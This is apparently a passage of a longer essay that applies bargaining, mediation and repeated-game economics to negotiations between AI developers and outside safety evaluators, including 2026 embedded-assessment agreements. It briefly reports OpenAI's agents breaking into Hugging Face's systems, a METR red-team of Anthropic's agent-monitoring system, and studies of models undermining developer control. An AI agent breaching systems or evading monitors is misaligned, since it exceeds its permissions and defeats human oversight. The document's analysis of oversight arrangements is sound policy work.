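Economists have studied bargaining over uncertain losses most closely in lawsuits, where the two sides can settle or let a court decide. Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, applies Nash's solution to a standard model. If the plaintiff has a probability p of winning damages of J, and the trial costs the plaintiff c_P and the defendant c_D, they settle for

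pJ + (c_D − c_P)/2

Suppose a plaintiff has an even chance of winning a $10 million claim, and a trial would cost each side $1 million. The plaintiff expects to gain $4 million from a trial after costs, and the defendant expects to lose $6 million. They can settle anywhere between those amounts, and the formula gives $5 million. If the trial would cost the defendant $2 million instead, the formula would give $5.5 million.

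Optimism can leave no settlement that both parties would accept. If the plaintiff thinks it has a 70% chance of winning and the defendant thinks the chance is 40%, the plaintiff wants at least $6 million and the defendant will pay at most $5 million. In this model, the parties go to trial whenever their disagreement over expected damages, here $3 million, exceeds their combined trial costs of $2 million. Spier and Prescott cite laboratory experiments in which people randomly assigned to a side made assessments that favoured it, and this bias was associated with failed negotiations. They also cite a study of practising lawyers in which overconfidence did not decrease with experience.

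In the worked case, the developer and evaluator can disagree more and still reach a deal. If the developer's sincere estimate is 0.1%, the joint gain falls from $500 million to $356 million. The talks then fail only if the evaluator's estimate is below about 0.44%.

Gans then asks when the parties would pay for a perfect prediction of the verdict. If they agree about the odds, they settle first and avoid the cost of the prediction. If their optimism would otherwise lead them to trial, one of them may buy it. In the example above, each side would pay up to $1 million, the trial cost it expects to avoid. The buyer discloses only a favourable prediction, but the other side can infer an unfavourable one from its silence. Safety testing is similar, but an evaluation of an AI model is much less conclusive than a perfect prediction, so a developer and an evaluator could both read the result and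 still disagree.

Settlement can also fail because one side knows more than the other. In *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (1984), Lucian Bebchuk studied an uninformed party that makes a single offer to an informed one. Suppose the defendant in the $10 million case knows whether its chance of losing is 20% or 80%, while the plaintiff considers both equally likely. A defendant with a strong case will pay up to $3 million to settle, and one with a weak case will pay up to $9 million. If the plaintiff demands $3 million, both kinds of defendant accept. If it demands $9 million, those with weak cases accept and those with strong cases go to trial, where the plaintiff expects to earn $1 million after costs. The plaintiff chooses the higher demand because it brings in $5 million on average, so half the cases go to trial. Economists call this screening, because the offer separates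 the two kinds of defendant.

In *Settlement, Litigation, and the Allocation of Litigation Costs*, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde (1986) instead let the informed party make the demand, so the demand becomes a signal. Suppose the defendant is certain to lose, and only the plaintiff knows whether its damages are $6 million or $10 million. Counting its own trial costs, the defendant would pay up to $7 million or $11 million, respectively, to avoid court. If it accepted every $11 million demand, plaintiffs with small damages would demand $11 million too. To make lying unprofitable, it must refuse at least two-thirds of these demands. Plaintiffs with large damages still demand $11 million, because even going to trial leaves them better off than settling for $7 million.

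An evaluator with strong private evidence of danger is in a similar position to that plaintiff. If developers gave in whenever an evaluator demanded expensive safeguards, an evaluator that cared only about avoiding an incident would demand them for every model. So even a developer that takes evaluators seriously may resist some honest warnings. However, no final ruling will ever establish whether the evaluator's estimate was right, as one would for the plaintiff's damages.

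### Why some good deals never happen

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an item, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a trade every time it would benefit both, unless an outsider adds money or someone has to take part against their interests. The theorem assumes that the two values are independent and that neither side can be sure in advance that the buyer's is higher.

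Suppose the public is buying safeguards from a developer. Their value to the public and their cost to the developer are each equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 billion. If both sides knew both figures, they would agree half the time, for an average gain of $167 million. When each side knows only its own figure, the best procedure that Myerson and Satterthwaite found gains an average of $141 million, or 84% as much.

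One simple procedure reaches this limit. Both sides write down a price at the same time. If the public's offer is at least as high as the developer's demand, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, the developer demands two-thirds of its cost plus $250 million, and the public offers two-thirds of its value plus $83 million. If the safeguards cost the developer $400 million and are worth $600 million to the public, the developer demands $517 million and the public offers $483 million, so they miss a deal that would have gained them $200 million in total. In this equilibrium, they agree only when the total gain is at least $250 million, which happens 28% of the time.

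An outside subsidy could recover the missing deals. If the developer received whatever the safeguards were worth to the public, and the public paid whatever they cost the developer, neither would have a reason to misstate its own value. But the outsider would have to cover the gap between the two payments, which averages $167 million, to recover $26 million of lost gains. The 84% limit also applies when a mediator runs the procedure.

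The theorem is less discouraging when both sides know that a deal must be worthwhile. In the worked case, the developer never needs more than $300 million to install the safeguards, and the public will pay up to $640 million. If everyone knows this, a fixed price of $350 million succeeds whatever the developer believes, but there is a risk that nobody does. The theorem also assumes that the two sides' values are independent. Here, both depend on the same unknown probability of an incident, so each side can learn from the other's offer.

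### Betting on the incident

Two parties who disagree about a probability can make a payment depend on what happens. Suppose the developer promises to pay the public an extra $1 billion if there is an incident. The developer puts the chance of an incident at 0.1%, so it expects the promise to cost $1 million, while the evaluator puts the chance at 1% and values the promise at $10 million. If the developer is paid $5.5 million for the promise, each side expects to gain $4.5 million.

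These gains can't both be real, because there is only one true probability. If it is 1%, the developer has sold a promise worth $10 million for little more than half its value. A bet is more useful when it allows a safety agreement that would otherwise fail. Suppose the evaluator's estimate is 0.4%, so the public will pay at most $256 million for safeguards, while a developer that puts the probability at 0.1% needs $284 million. They can close the gap by betting on a more likely event, such as whether a study after the release finds the model dangerous. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing an incident, the evaluator's estimate implies an 8% chance that the model is dangerous, and the developer's implies 2%.

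The public could pay the developer $295 million now, and the developer could promise to return $500 million if the study finds danger. On average, the developer expects to return $10 million and keep $285 million. The public expects to get back $40 million on average, for a net payment of $255 million. Both accept, and the developer installs the safeguards.

Some litigants bargain over an uncertain verdict by signing a high-low agreement, in which they go to trial but set a minimum and a maximum payment in advance. Spier and Prescott describe a medical malpractice case in which such an agreement cut a $30 million jury award to $5.3 million. About 80% of more than 2,700 cases in one New York programme of short jury trials had high-low agreements. At one large insurer, disputed claims with above-average risk were four to five times more likely to have them than safer claims. These agreements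 can reduce risk, but they can also let optimistic litigants gamble on winning.

In Spier and Prescott's model, the option of making such contracts makes going to court more attractive, so fewer disputes settle fully and spending on trials rises. A developer and an evaluator who could bet on their disagreement might likewise feel less need to resolve it. Contracts with outside investors reduce settlements even further in the model, and may leave the parties bearing more total risk.

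Insolvency limits bets on the incident itself. After a $100 billion loss, the developer in the worked case already owes victims all of its $20 billion, so an extra $1 billion for the public would come out of the victims' compensation. The developer could put the $1 billion in escrow with a third party in advance. But if it could earn 6 percentage points more by investing the money in its business, a year of escrow would cost it $60 million, far more than the $9 million the two sides together expect to gain. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) adds that escrow can't hold wealth a party does not have yet, which rules out promises based on future AI profits unless courts will enforce them.

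A solvent developer that accepts $5.5 million for the $1 billion promise also reveals that it believes the risk is below 0.55%. The developer knows more about its model than the evaluator does, so the evaluator should lower its own estimate and may no longer want the bet. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) showed that private information alone gives rational people no reason to bet if they began with the same beliefs. An offer to bet can still be useful evidence even if nobody takes it, unless the developer expects to be bankrupt after an incident, because it can then promise anything without expecting to pay.

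Parties that agree about the odds can also gain from a conditional deal if they dislike risk. Forethought gives the example of two great powers with an equal chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or only one. If a power values each tenfold increase in its resources equally, this gamble is worth the same to it as a certain 100 units, so both would much prefer to share and get 5,000 each. They have to agree while the outcome is uncertain, because a power that knows it will win has no reason to share. The same reasoning favours settling an evaluator's publication rights before the evaluation starts, because a developer has more to gain from blocking an embarrassing finding once it has seen it.

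### The first embedded assessments

In 2026, developers and evaluators negotiated mostly over access and publication. Access can produce the same conflict as safeguards. In the worked case, a perfect test is worth $740 million to society but only $100 million to the developer. If the developer expected to lose $300 million because evaluators might leak its secrets, it would refuse them access, even though granting it would leave society $440 million better off.

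The talks concerned embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside a company with access similar to that of its own staff. Charnock and colleagues describe the first such assessment, from March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August under stricter publication terms. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators had no right to reveal any redactions on their own. Readers of the summary therefore couldn't tell whether a subject was missing because it was harmless, unexamined or redacted.

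The same two organisations also investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the planned two days at OpenAI grew to six over three visits. The researchers received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, and that one of the researchers later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

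METR and Redwood told Reuters that OpenAI's comments led them to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, but that apart from redactions, the changes removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting evaluators after an incident affected what they wrote and redacted. In bargaining terms, the evaluators' disagreement point was no access, either then or at the next company.

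### What the companies asked for

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. It then set out seven principles for assessors, including time for a developer to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

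Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control, because they feared reports would reveal trade secrets. The companies and evaluators also discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and stopping anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One contract Reuters saw barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

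Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. Anthropic did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, that it redacted confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

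A developer that fears leaks can reasonably ask for some control, particularly when the evaluator also works with rivals. But information that would help a competitor often also shows how dangerous a model is, so a broad right to protect secrets can also let the developer hide bad results.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company still relies on employees to tell it where to look. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both sides' accounts.

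OpenAI said the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers called this a pretext and said the company was punishing them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that, in his exit call, OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

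Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three researchers said they had communicated with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives. They also said that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. They urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon its outside evaluators. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to the evaluators.

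The public evidence doesn't establish which account of the dismissals is right. The researchers also say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. That claim matters to the negotiations whatever the reason for the dismissals, because an evaluator may learn less than its contract allows if employees are unsure which conversations could get them fired.

### What they agreed

On 15 October, Anthropic announced terms more favourable to evaluators. Reuters reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may question these publicly without revealing what they cover.

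Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, including SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third, including METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Anthropic says it restricts newcomers because they need time to learn how its models work and build a relationship. Another possible explanation is that newcomers have less bargaining power. METR is well known, so its refusal to take part would embarrass a company more than a new firm's would. The terms may also have improved because developers had more to lose if talks failed. By October, both chief executives had made public promises, and more than 200 researchers had signed a letter demanding minimum conditions for evaluators.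 A shared minimum makes it harder for a developer to find an evaluator who will accept less.

Even under the third tier, a developer and an evaluator could disagree about what counts as a narrow redaction, given how much evidence Anthropic later removed from METR's assessment of its research.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its own agreements with four organisations, on differing terms, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire, another of the four, will analyse models during training,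 mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week review. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment and controls its report, though OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether these restrictions affected its conclusions. It says its access is not "employee-like".

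Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes an unusual rule that lets Apollo publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's right to describe these restrictions is valuable because readers who know that something is missing can trust the report less.

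Critics compared the agreements with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing credible evaluators but agrees that it has not kept Altman's promise.

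Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could make only narrow redactions, and the evaluator would say whether they affected its conclusions. The developer would also have to give a reason for refusing any request for information. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to this among the 2026 agreements.

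Disclosure can't fix one restriction in OpenAI's agreement with Transluce. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will examine at least one. It will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on them, but insurers, regulators and the public would have no new evidence for pricing the risk.

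## What can a mediator add?

A developer and an evaluator may each withhold information that would help them agree, because the other side could use it against them. For instance, a developer that states the lowest payment it would accept to install safeguards also reveals how dangerous it thinks its model is. A neutral mediator can collect such information from both sides and pass on only part of it.

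### Mediators, go-betweens and arbitrators

In game theory, a mediator takes a private report from each party and then recommends what to do, following a rule that everyone knows in advance. The mediator can be a computer program, and the parties are free to ignore its recommendation. Roger Myerson developed much of this theory.

Mediators often carry offers between people in separate rooms, a practice called shuttle diplomacy. Gottardi and Mezzetti, in *Shuttle Diplomacy*, model a go-between who also helps each side discover the costs and benefits of settling. An arbitrator, by contrast, hears both sides and imposes a decision.

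In theory, an arbitrator can achieve anything a mediator can, by imposing what the mediator would have recommended, and a mediator can achieve anything the parties could by talking directly. The important question is how much a mediator improves on direct talks, and how much an arbitrator improves on a mediator.

### Why noise can make people more honest

In the earlier example of cheap talk, a regulator sets safeguards on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the developer knows the right level, and it wants safeguards 0.2 less strict than that. If the two talk directly, the developer can credibly say only whether the right level is above or below 0.9.

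A mediator can move that dividing line to 0.8, which gives the regulator more information. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues prove in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (2009) that the best mediator has to add noise. Under their rule, the developer in this example privately tells the mediator the right level. If it is above 0.8, the mediator recommends 0.8. If it is lower, the mediator recommends 0.4 with probability 15/16 and 0.8 with probability 1/16.

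The regulator has no reason to overrule either recommendation. When it hears 0.4, the right level is between 0 and 0.8, so 0.4 is the best guess. When it hears 0.8, the right level is usually between 0.8 and 1, but one time in five the recommendation is noise, which brings the average down from 0.9 to 0.8.

That milder response gives the developer a reason to report honestly. If the right level is exactly 0.8, the developer wants 0.6, which is equally far from 0.4 and 0.8. If the right level is higher, it prefers a recommendation of 0.8, and if it is lower, it prefers the best chance of 0.4. Without the noise, the regulator would respond to a high report with 0.9, and a developer whose right level was just above 0.8 would pretend it was lower. The developer couldn't add the noise itself, because whenever the random draw required the stricter message, it would rather send the other one.

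When the bias b is at most 1/2, the best mediator reduces the regulator's average loss to b(1 − b)/3.

| How the regulator learns from the developer | Average loss at a bias of 0.2 |
|---|---|
| No communication | 0.083 |
| One direct message | 0.061 |
| Best mediator | 0.053 |
| Best arbitrator | 0.029 |

The mediator removes about an eighth of the loss that remains after one direct message, and the developer gains by the same amount. A longer conversation might achieve part of this without a mediator. Goltsman and colleagues show that two rounds of talk match the best mediator when the bias is at most 1/8, but no conversation of limited length can do so when the bias is between 1/8 and 1/2. At a bias of 0.3, one direct message conveys no information, while a mediator lowers the loss from 0.083 to 0.070.

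The arbitrator does much better with a simple rule that lets the developer choose any level of 0.2 or higher. This works only if the regulator can't intervene afterwards. Otherwise the regulator would add 0.2 to most of the developer's choices, and the developer would adjust for that in advance.

### When both sides have something to hide

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, study two countries that each know whether they are militarily strong or weak. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, put numbers on a version of this model. Two players dispute 100 units, and fighting destroys 30 of them. A strong player takes all of the remaining 70 from a weak one, while equally matched players get 35 each. If each player is equally likely to be strong or weak, the best mediator uses these rules:

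| Private reports | Mediator's proposal |
|---|---|
| Both weak | 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | 70 to the strong player and 30 to the weak one, with a probability of 5/8; otherwise 50 each |
| Both strong | 50 each, with a probability of 1/2; otherwise the mediator walks out and they fight |

A strong player that is offered 50 can't tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. The opponent has a 3/7 chance of being weak, so fighting would also bring in 50 on average, and the player loses nothing by accepting. The threat of walking out discourages weak players from bluffing, because they expect 43.75 whether they admit weakness or claim strength. Fights break out only 12.5% of the time.

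An arbitrator would do no better than a mediator in this model. It would give the strong player 62.5, the average of the mediator's proposals, whenever the two players were unequal. A mediator can't openly propose 62.5, because the strong player would realise that its opponent was weak and fight for 70. Players who exchanged honest messages directly would fight at least 20% of the time, according to Hörner and colleagues' formulas.

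The mediator needs private meetings, a promise of confidentiality, and the ability to commit to walking out. A mediator who always kept trying for a deal would be no more effective than direct talks between the parties. Some institutions rule out confidential mediation. Hörner and colleagues note that the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement procedure requires all communications between the parties to be fully transparent.

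Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, conclude instead that a mediator can achieve nothing the parties couldn't achieve by talking directly. Hörner and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what each side keeps secret, which is its own cost of fighting in Fey and Ramsay's model and a strength that affects both sides in Hörner and colleagues' model. AI disputes involve both kinds of secret. Evidence that a model is dangerous matters to the developer and the public, while the revenue lost to a delay matters mainly to the developer. A mediator therefore looks more promising for disputes about evidence than for disputes about lost revenue.

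### Sealed offers in the worked case

In the earlier case, both sides privately put the risk at 0.4%, but the developer has publicly claimed 0.1%. The developer needs $236 million to install the safeguards, and the public would pay up to $256 million. But if the developer openly asked for $236 million, it would reveal that it believed the risk was 0.4%, because at 0.1% it would need $284 million. If the talks then failed, an insurer covering the developer's $20 billion could raise the premium from $20 million to $80 million. The developer might therefore insist on $284 million and lose the deal.

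Each side could instead give its limit privately to a mediator, who would announce only whether the two limits overlap. If both sides are honest and the limits overlap, they know that a price is worth negotiating. If the limits don't overlap, only the mediator will have seen the developer's figure.

Even announcing an overlap reveals to the evaluator that the developer's limit is at most $256 million, and therefore that the developer doesn't believe its public claim. If the mediator allowed repeated attempts, the evaluator could find the developer's limit by lowering its own figure until the overlap disappeared, so the mediator should allow only one attempt.

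Both sides also have a reason to misstate their limits. If the developer writes $250 million and the mediator announces an overlap, the developer learns that the public will pay at least $250 million and can hold out for that much. The public can gain in the same way by writing a low figure. If each side misstates its limit by more than $10 million, the overlap disappears and they lose a deal that both wanted. Setting the price halfway between the two written figures doesn't remove this incentive, because the developer could raise the price from $246 million to $253 million by writing $250 million.

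The mediator could avoid this by choosing a price, such as $246 million, and asking each side privately whether it accepts. Neither side's answer can change the price, so neither gains by lying if the talks end after both answer. But the mediator would have to find a price within a range only $20 million wide without knowing either side's limit.

### Bargainers who may be stubborn

Talks often continue after a proposal fails, which gives people a reason to reject a proposal they would otherwise accept. *Mediation in Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning, 2021) studies bargainers who may be stubborn, meaning they never accept less than a fixed share. Flexible bargainers pretend to be stubborn and hope the other side gives in first. In the worked case, a developer that sincerely believes the risk is 0.1% will never take less than $284 million, and a developer that privately believes the risk is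 1% can imitate it.

Suppose a mediator announces a compromise only if both sides privately accept it. A flexible bargainer that accepts and then hears nothing learns that the other side refused and is probably stubborn, so it gives in. The other side can foresee this, and it does better by refusing the compromise and waiting.

In Fanning's solution, the mediator sometimes announces nothing even when both sides have accepted, so silence is weaker evidence that the other side is stubborn. The working paper *Mediation in reputational bargaining* (Fanning, 2019) gives an example in which two people divide a dollar and a stubborn person demands 75 cents.

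| Chance that each bargainer is stubborn | Accepted deals that the mediator announces | Flexible bargainer's expected share without a mediator | With a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 79% | 25 cents | 40 cents |
| 50% | 38% | 25 cents | 30 cents |

A mediator can also help by choosing when to act. In *Optimal Dynamic Mediation*, Fanning (2023) finds that the best mediator collects private information immediately but waits before suggesting agreements. Mediators who earned a bonus for every quick settlement would have little reason to do either. Fanning suggests this may help explain why mediators usually charge by the hour.

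### Evidence from laboratories, car sales and courts

Casella and colleagues tested the 100-unit game on 144 people, mostly students. Participants played it both by messaging each other directly and through a computer mediator, whose rules stayed on display throughout.

| Chance that a player is strong | Weak players who admitted it directly | Weak players who admitted it to the computer | Predicted rate of peace with the computer |
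|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 31% | 57% | 87.5% |
| 1/3 | 30% | 64% | 77.8% |

The mediator made people much more honest, as the theory predicts, but it did not make peace more frequent. Rates of peace were well below the predictions. Untrained participants who acted as mediators did no better.

One reason is that the best mediator's rules work only if players make no mistakes. A strong player offered 50 is exactly indifferent between accepting and fighting, provided that every weak player is honest. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, fighting yields 50.3 on average, so the strong player should reject the offer. Casella and colleagues found that people's mistakes only slightly reduced their own payoffs but caused many more fights. They also describe an earlier experiment in which only one side had private information, as in the example of the developer and the regulator. In that experiment,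 mediation made people more truthful and moderately raised their payoffs.

Evidence from real negotiations is more encouraging, but it gives less insight into why mediation works. *Intermediaries in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang, 2021) analysed tens of thousands of negotiations between businesses over used cars, all mediated by telephone. The best mediators were 22% more likely to close a deal than the worst. They succeeded by helping people to agree faster, not by pressing those who disagreed to continue. An earlier version, *Mediation in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang, 2020), describes the assignment of mediators as close to random, which makes it less likely that the best ones got easier cases. But every negotiation had a mediator, so the comparison can't show how much mediation adds.

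According to Fanning's working paper, a randomised study of child custody disputes by Emery and colleagues (1991) found that 89% of cases offered mediation settled out of court, against 28% of the others. Mediation also halved the time it took to reach an agreement and left parents more satisfied. These effects are very large, but some of the benefit may have come from mediators calming people down and helping them understand each other's grievances. The study is therefore good evidence for mediation as a service, but only weak evidence for the value of filtering or adding noise. Separating parents also differ greatly from a developer and an evaluator arguing about a 1% risk to other people.

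### Who could mediate AI safety disputes?

A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute can understand the technical evidence. But it also tests models, so it may have its own findings to defend, and developers may fear that their secrets will reach a regulator. An association such as the AI Evaluator Forum understands the methods but consists of evaluators, who are one side of the dispute. Professional dispute-resolution bodies have less stake in the result and more experience of confidential talks, but would need to hire technical experts. A professional mediator with a technical adviser whom both sides accept seems most promising.

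Yamaguchi points out that real intermediaries often share interests with one of the parties, so a mediator between AI developers and evaluators should receive the same pay whatever the outcome and do no other business with either side. It also needs to be able to walk away without a deal, which may be difficult for a government body that ministers expect to produce one.

Committing to a noisy rule would be harder still. A computer program that both sides could inspect would secure the commitment, as in Casella and colleagues' experiment. But under the earlier rule for safeguards, the program would, by design, recommend 0.8 instead of 0.4 in 5% of all cases. A regulator would struggle to defend that to a company that had to pay for the extra safeguards, or to a public that learned some safety advice was random.

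Developers will also want to know that what they tell a mediator can't be used against them in court, where evidence that they ignored a danger could help to prove recklessness. The law could protect offers and statements made during mediation. It shouldn't protect the underlying test results, because a developer could then hide a bad result from the courts by showing it to a mediator first.

Disputes over redactions would be a sensible place to start using mediation. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR can publicly object to a redaction but can't reveal what it covers. A mediator who could read the passage might suggest wording that keeps the safety finding and removes the trade secret. If Anthropic and METR agreed in advance to accept the mediator's decision, the mediator would become an arbitrator.

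### What a private settlement hides

The strongest objection to confidential mediation is that other people may need the information. Suppose the developer and the evaluator privately agree on safeguards for a model with a 1% risk, and four other developers have models with the same fault. The safeguards would bring society an average net gain of $500 million per model. If publishing the fault would have led the other four developers to install them, keeping it secret costs society $2 billion.

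Supporters of confidentiality can reply that without it the developer might never have revealed the fault. That is a good reason to protect offers, limits and private estimates of risk, but a weaker reason to hide test results and agreed safeguards. Publishing the agreed safeguards would let insurers and regulators see what had changed, although they might also infer some of what the developer had admitted.

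A mediator may also learn of a danger so serious that it would be wrong to stay silent. The rules could require it to warn the authorities in such cases, but developers would then have the most reason to hide evidence from the mediator when the danger was greatest.

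## What changes when the parties meet again and again?

A developer and an evaluator usually deal with each other more than once, because developers keep releasing models. METR, for example, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 alone. An evaluator that expects more work of this kind risks losing it by misleading people, even if no law or contract would punish the deception.

### When honesty pays

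In the worked case, the evaluator believes the risk is 1%. It could please the developer by reporting 0.3%, which is just low enough to make the safeguards look unnecessary. Let g be the evaluator's one-time gain from understating the risk, and r what it earns from each release while people trust it, in fees, donations or influence. If people find out, it loses all its later earnings.

The discount factor d is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the evaluator puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. Its future earnings are therefore worth r(d + d² + d³ + ...), which equals r d/(1 − d). If its chance of being found out is q, it does best to stay honest when

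q r d / (1 − d) ≥ g

The same condition applies to an evaluator that plans to shade every report until somebody notices. At a d of 0.9, the future is worth nine rounds of earnings, which gives these minimum values of r:

| Chance of being found out | Earnings per round needed for honesty |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.11g |
| 20%, the share of audits that experts repeated in Gujarat | 0.56g |
| 10% | 1.1g |
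| 1%, if only an incident would expose the evaluator | 11g |

The discount factor also depends on how likely a next round is. If the evaluator thinks the chance is 50%, its d falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and it needs to earn 1.2g per round even when detection is certain. If everyone knows which round is the last, the evaluator has nothing to lose by shading in that round. People will then distrust its last report whatever it does earlier, so it also has nothing to lose by shading in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A developer that expects one release to put it permanently ahead of its rivals may have a similarly weak reason to protect its reputation.

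Mistaken punishment also weakens the incentive to be honest. Suppose an evaluator that shades has a 20% chance of losing people's trust. If an honest evaluator also has a 10% chance of losing it in each round, the earnings needed to keep an evaluator honest rise from 0.56g to 2.1g, because honesty gives less protection and the evaluator expects a shorter career.

### How people behave in repeated games

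Economists have tested these ideas with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, but each does better still by cheating. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 people. In the repeated games, a random draw after each round decided whether the same pair would play again. The players knew the probability of continuing, which serves as the discount factor.

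The table shows the survey's estimates of how often people cooperate in the first round. The estimates are for games in which a player who cheats a cooperative partner gains half as much as mutual cooperation is worth, and the partner loses the same amount.

| Games played so far, including this one | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 55% | 62% |
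| 7 | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| 15 | 20% | 50% | 81% |

People take future meetings into account, but mostly after they have practised with several partners. Developers and evaluators get far less practice, because only a handful of organisations are involved and each relationship lasts for years.

When cheating is always visible and mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round, the honesty condition becomes d ≥ g/(1 + g). By the seventh game, 49% of players cooperated where the experiment met this condition, compared with 14% where it did not. Meeting the condition was not enough for high cooperation, which occurred only in games where cooperating was the better choice even for players who thought their partner might well cheat. An evaluator that expects its competitors to slant their reports faces a similar problem, because it may lose its access to developers before it benefits from being honest.

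Dal Bó and Fréchette also review experiments in which players couldn't see exactly what their partners had done. In one, the computer reversed each choice with probability one in eight. Many players still cooperated, but they became more forgiving, either waiting for a second or third bad result before punishing their partner or going back to cooperating after punishing them. Such strategies accounted for about 74% of play, compared with 47% when players could see each other's choices. This suggests that a regulator should not abandon an evaluator after one disputed report. But the signals in this experiment were right seven times out of eight, which makes them much more informative than AI incidents, since even a dangerous model in the worked case causes no incident 95% of the time.

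### Learning from disasters that rarely happen

A release without an incident is slightly more likely under the developer's estimate of 0.1% than under the evaluator's estimate of 1%, by a ratio of 0.999 to 0.99, or about 1.009. If both estimates start out equally credible, 12 monthly releases without an incident raise the probability that the developer is right from 50% to only 53%.

About 331 releases would have to pass without an incident before the evidence favoured the developer's estimate by twenty to one, because (0.999/0.99)³³¹ is about 20. At one release a month, that would take more than 27 years. If the evaluator were right, 331 releases would cause an average of 3.3 incidents and $331 billion of damage. The calculation assumes that every release carries the same risk, although the models would change many times in that period.

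With safeguards, it takes even longer to learn whose estimates were better, though that is no reason to skip them. The two estimates fall to 0.02% and 0.2%, and it takes about 1,660 incident-free releases to reach the same odds.

A single incident would favour the evaluator by about ten to one, but by then punishment may be useless. The developer would already owe victims everything it could pay. The evaluator might lose future work, but so might every honest evaluator if the government closed the industry or took over testing. The prospect of losing work deters shading only if honest evaluators would fare better afterwards.

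Near misses provide evidence sooner than incidents do. In the earlier punitive damages example, the model had a 10% chance of causing a near miss. If near misses are always ten times as likely as incidents, the developer's estimate implies a 1% chance. Only 32 releases without a near miss would then favour the developer's estimate by twenty to one, while two near misses in quick succession would favour the evaluator's by almost a hundred to one.

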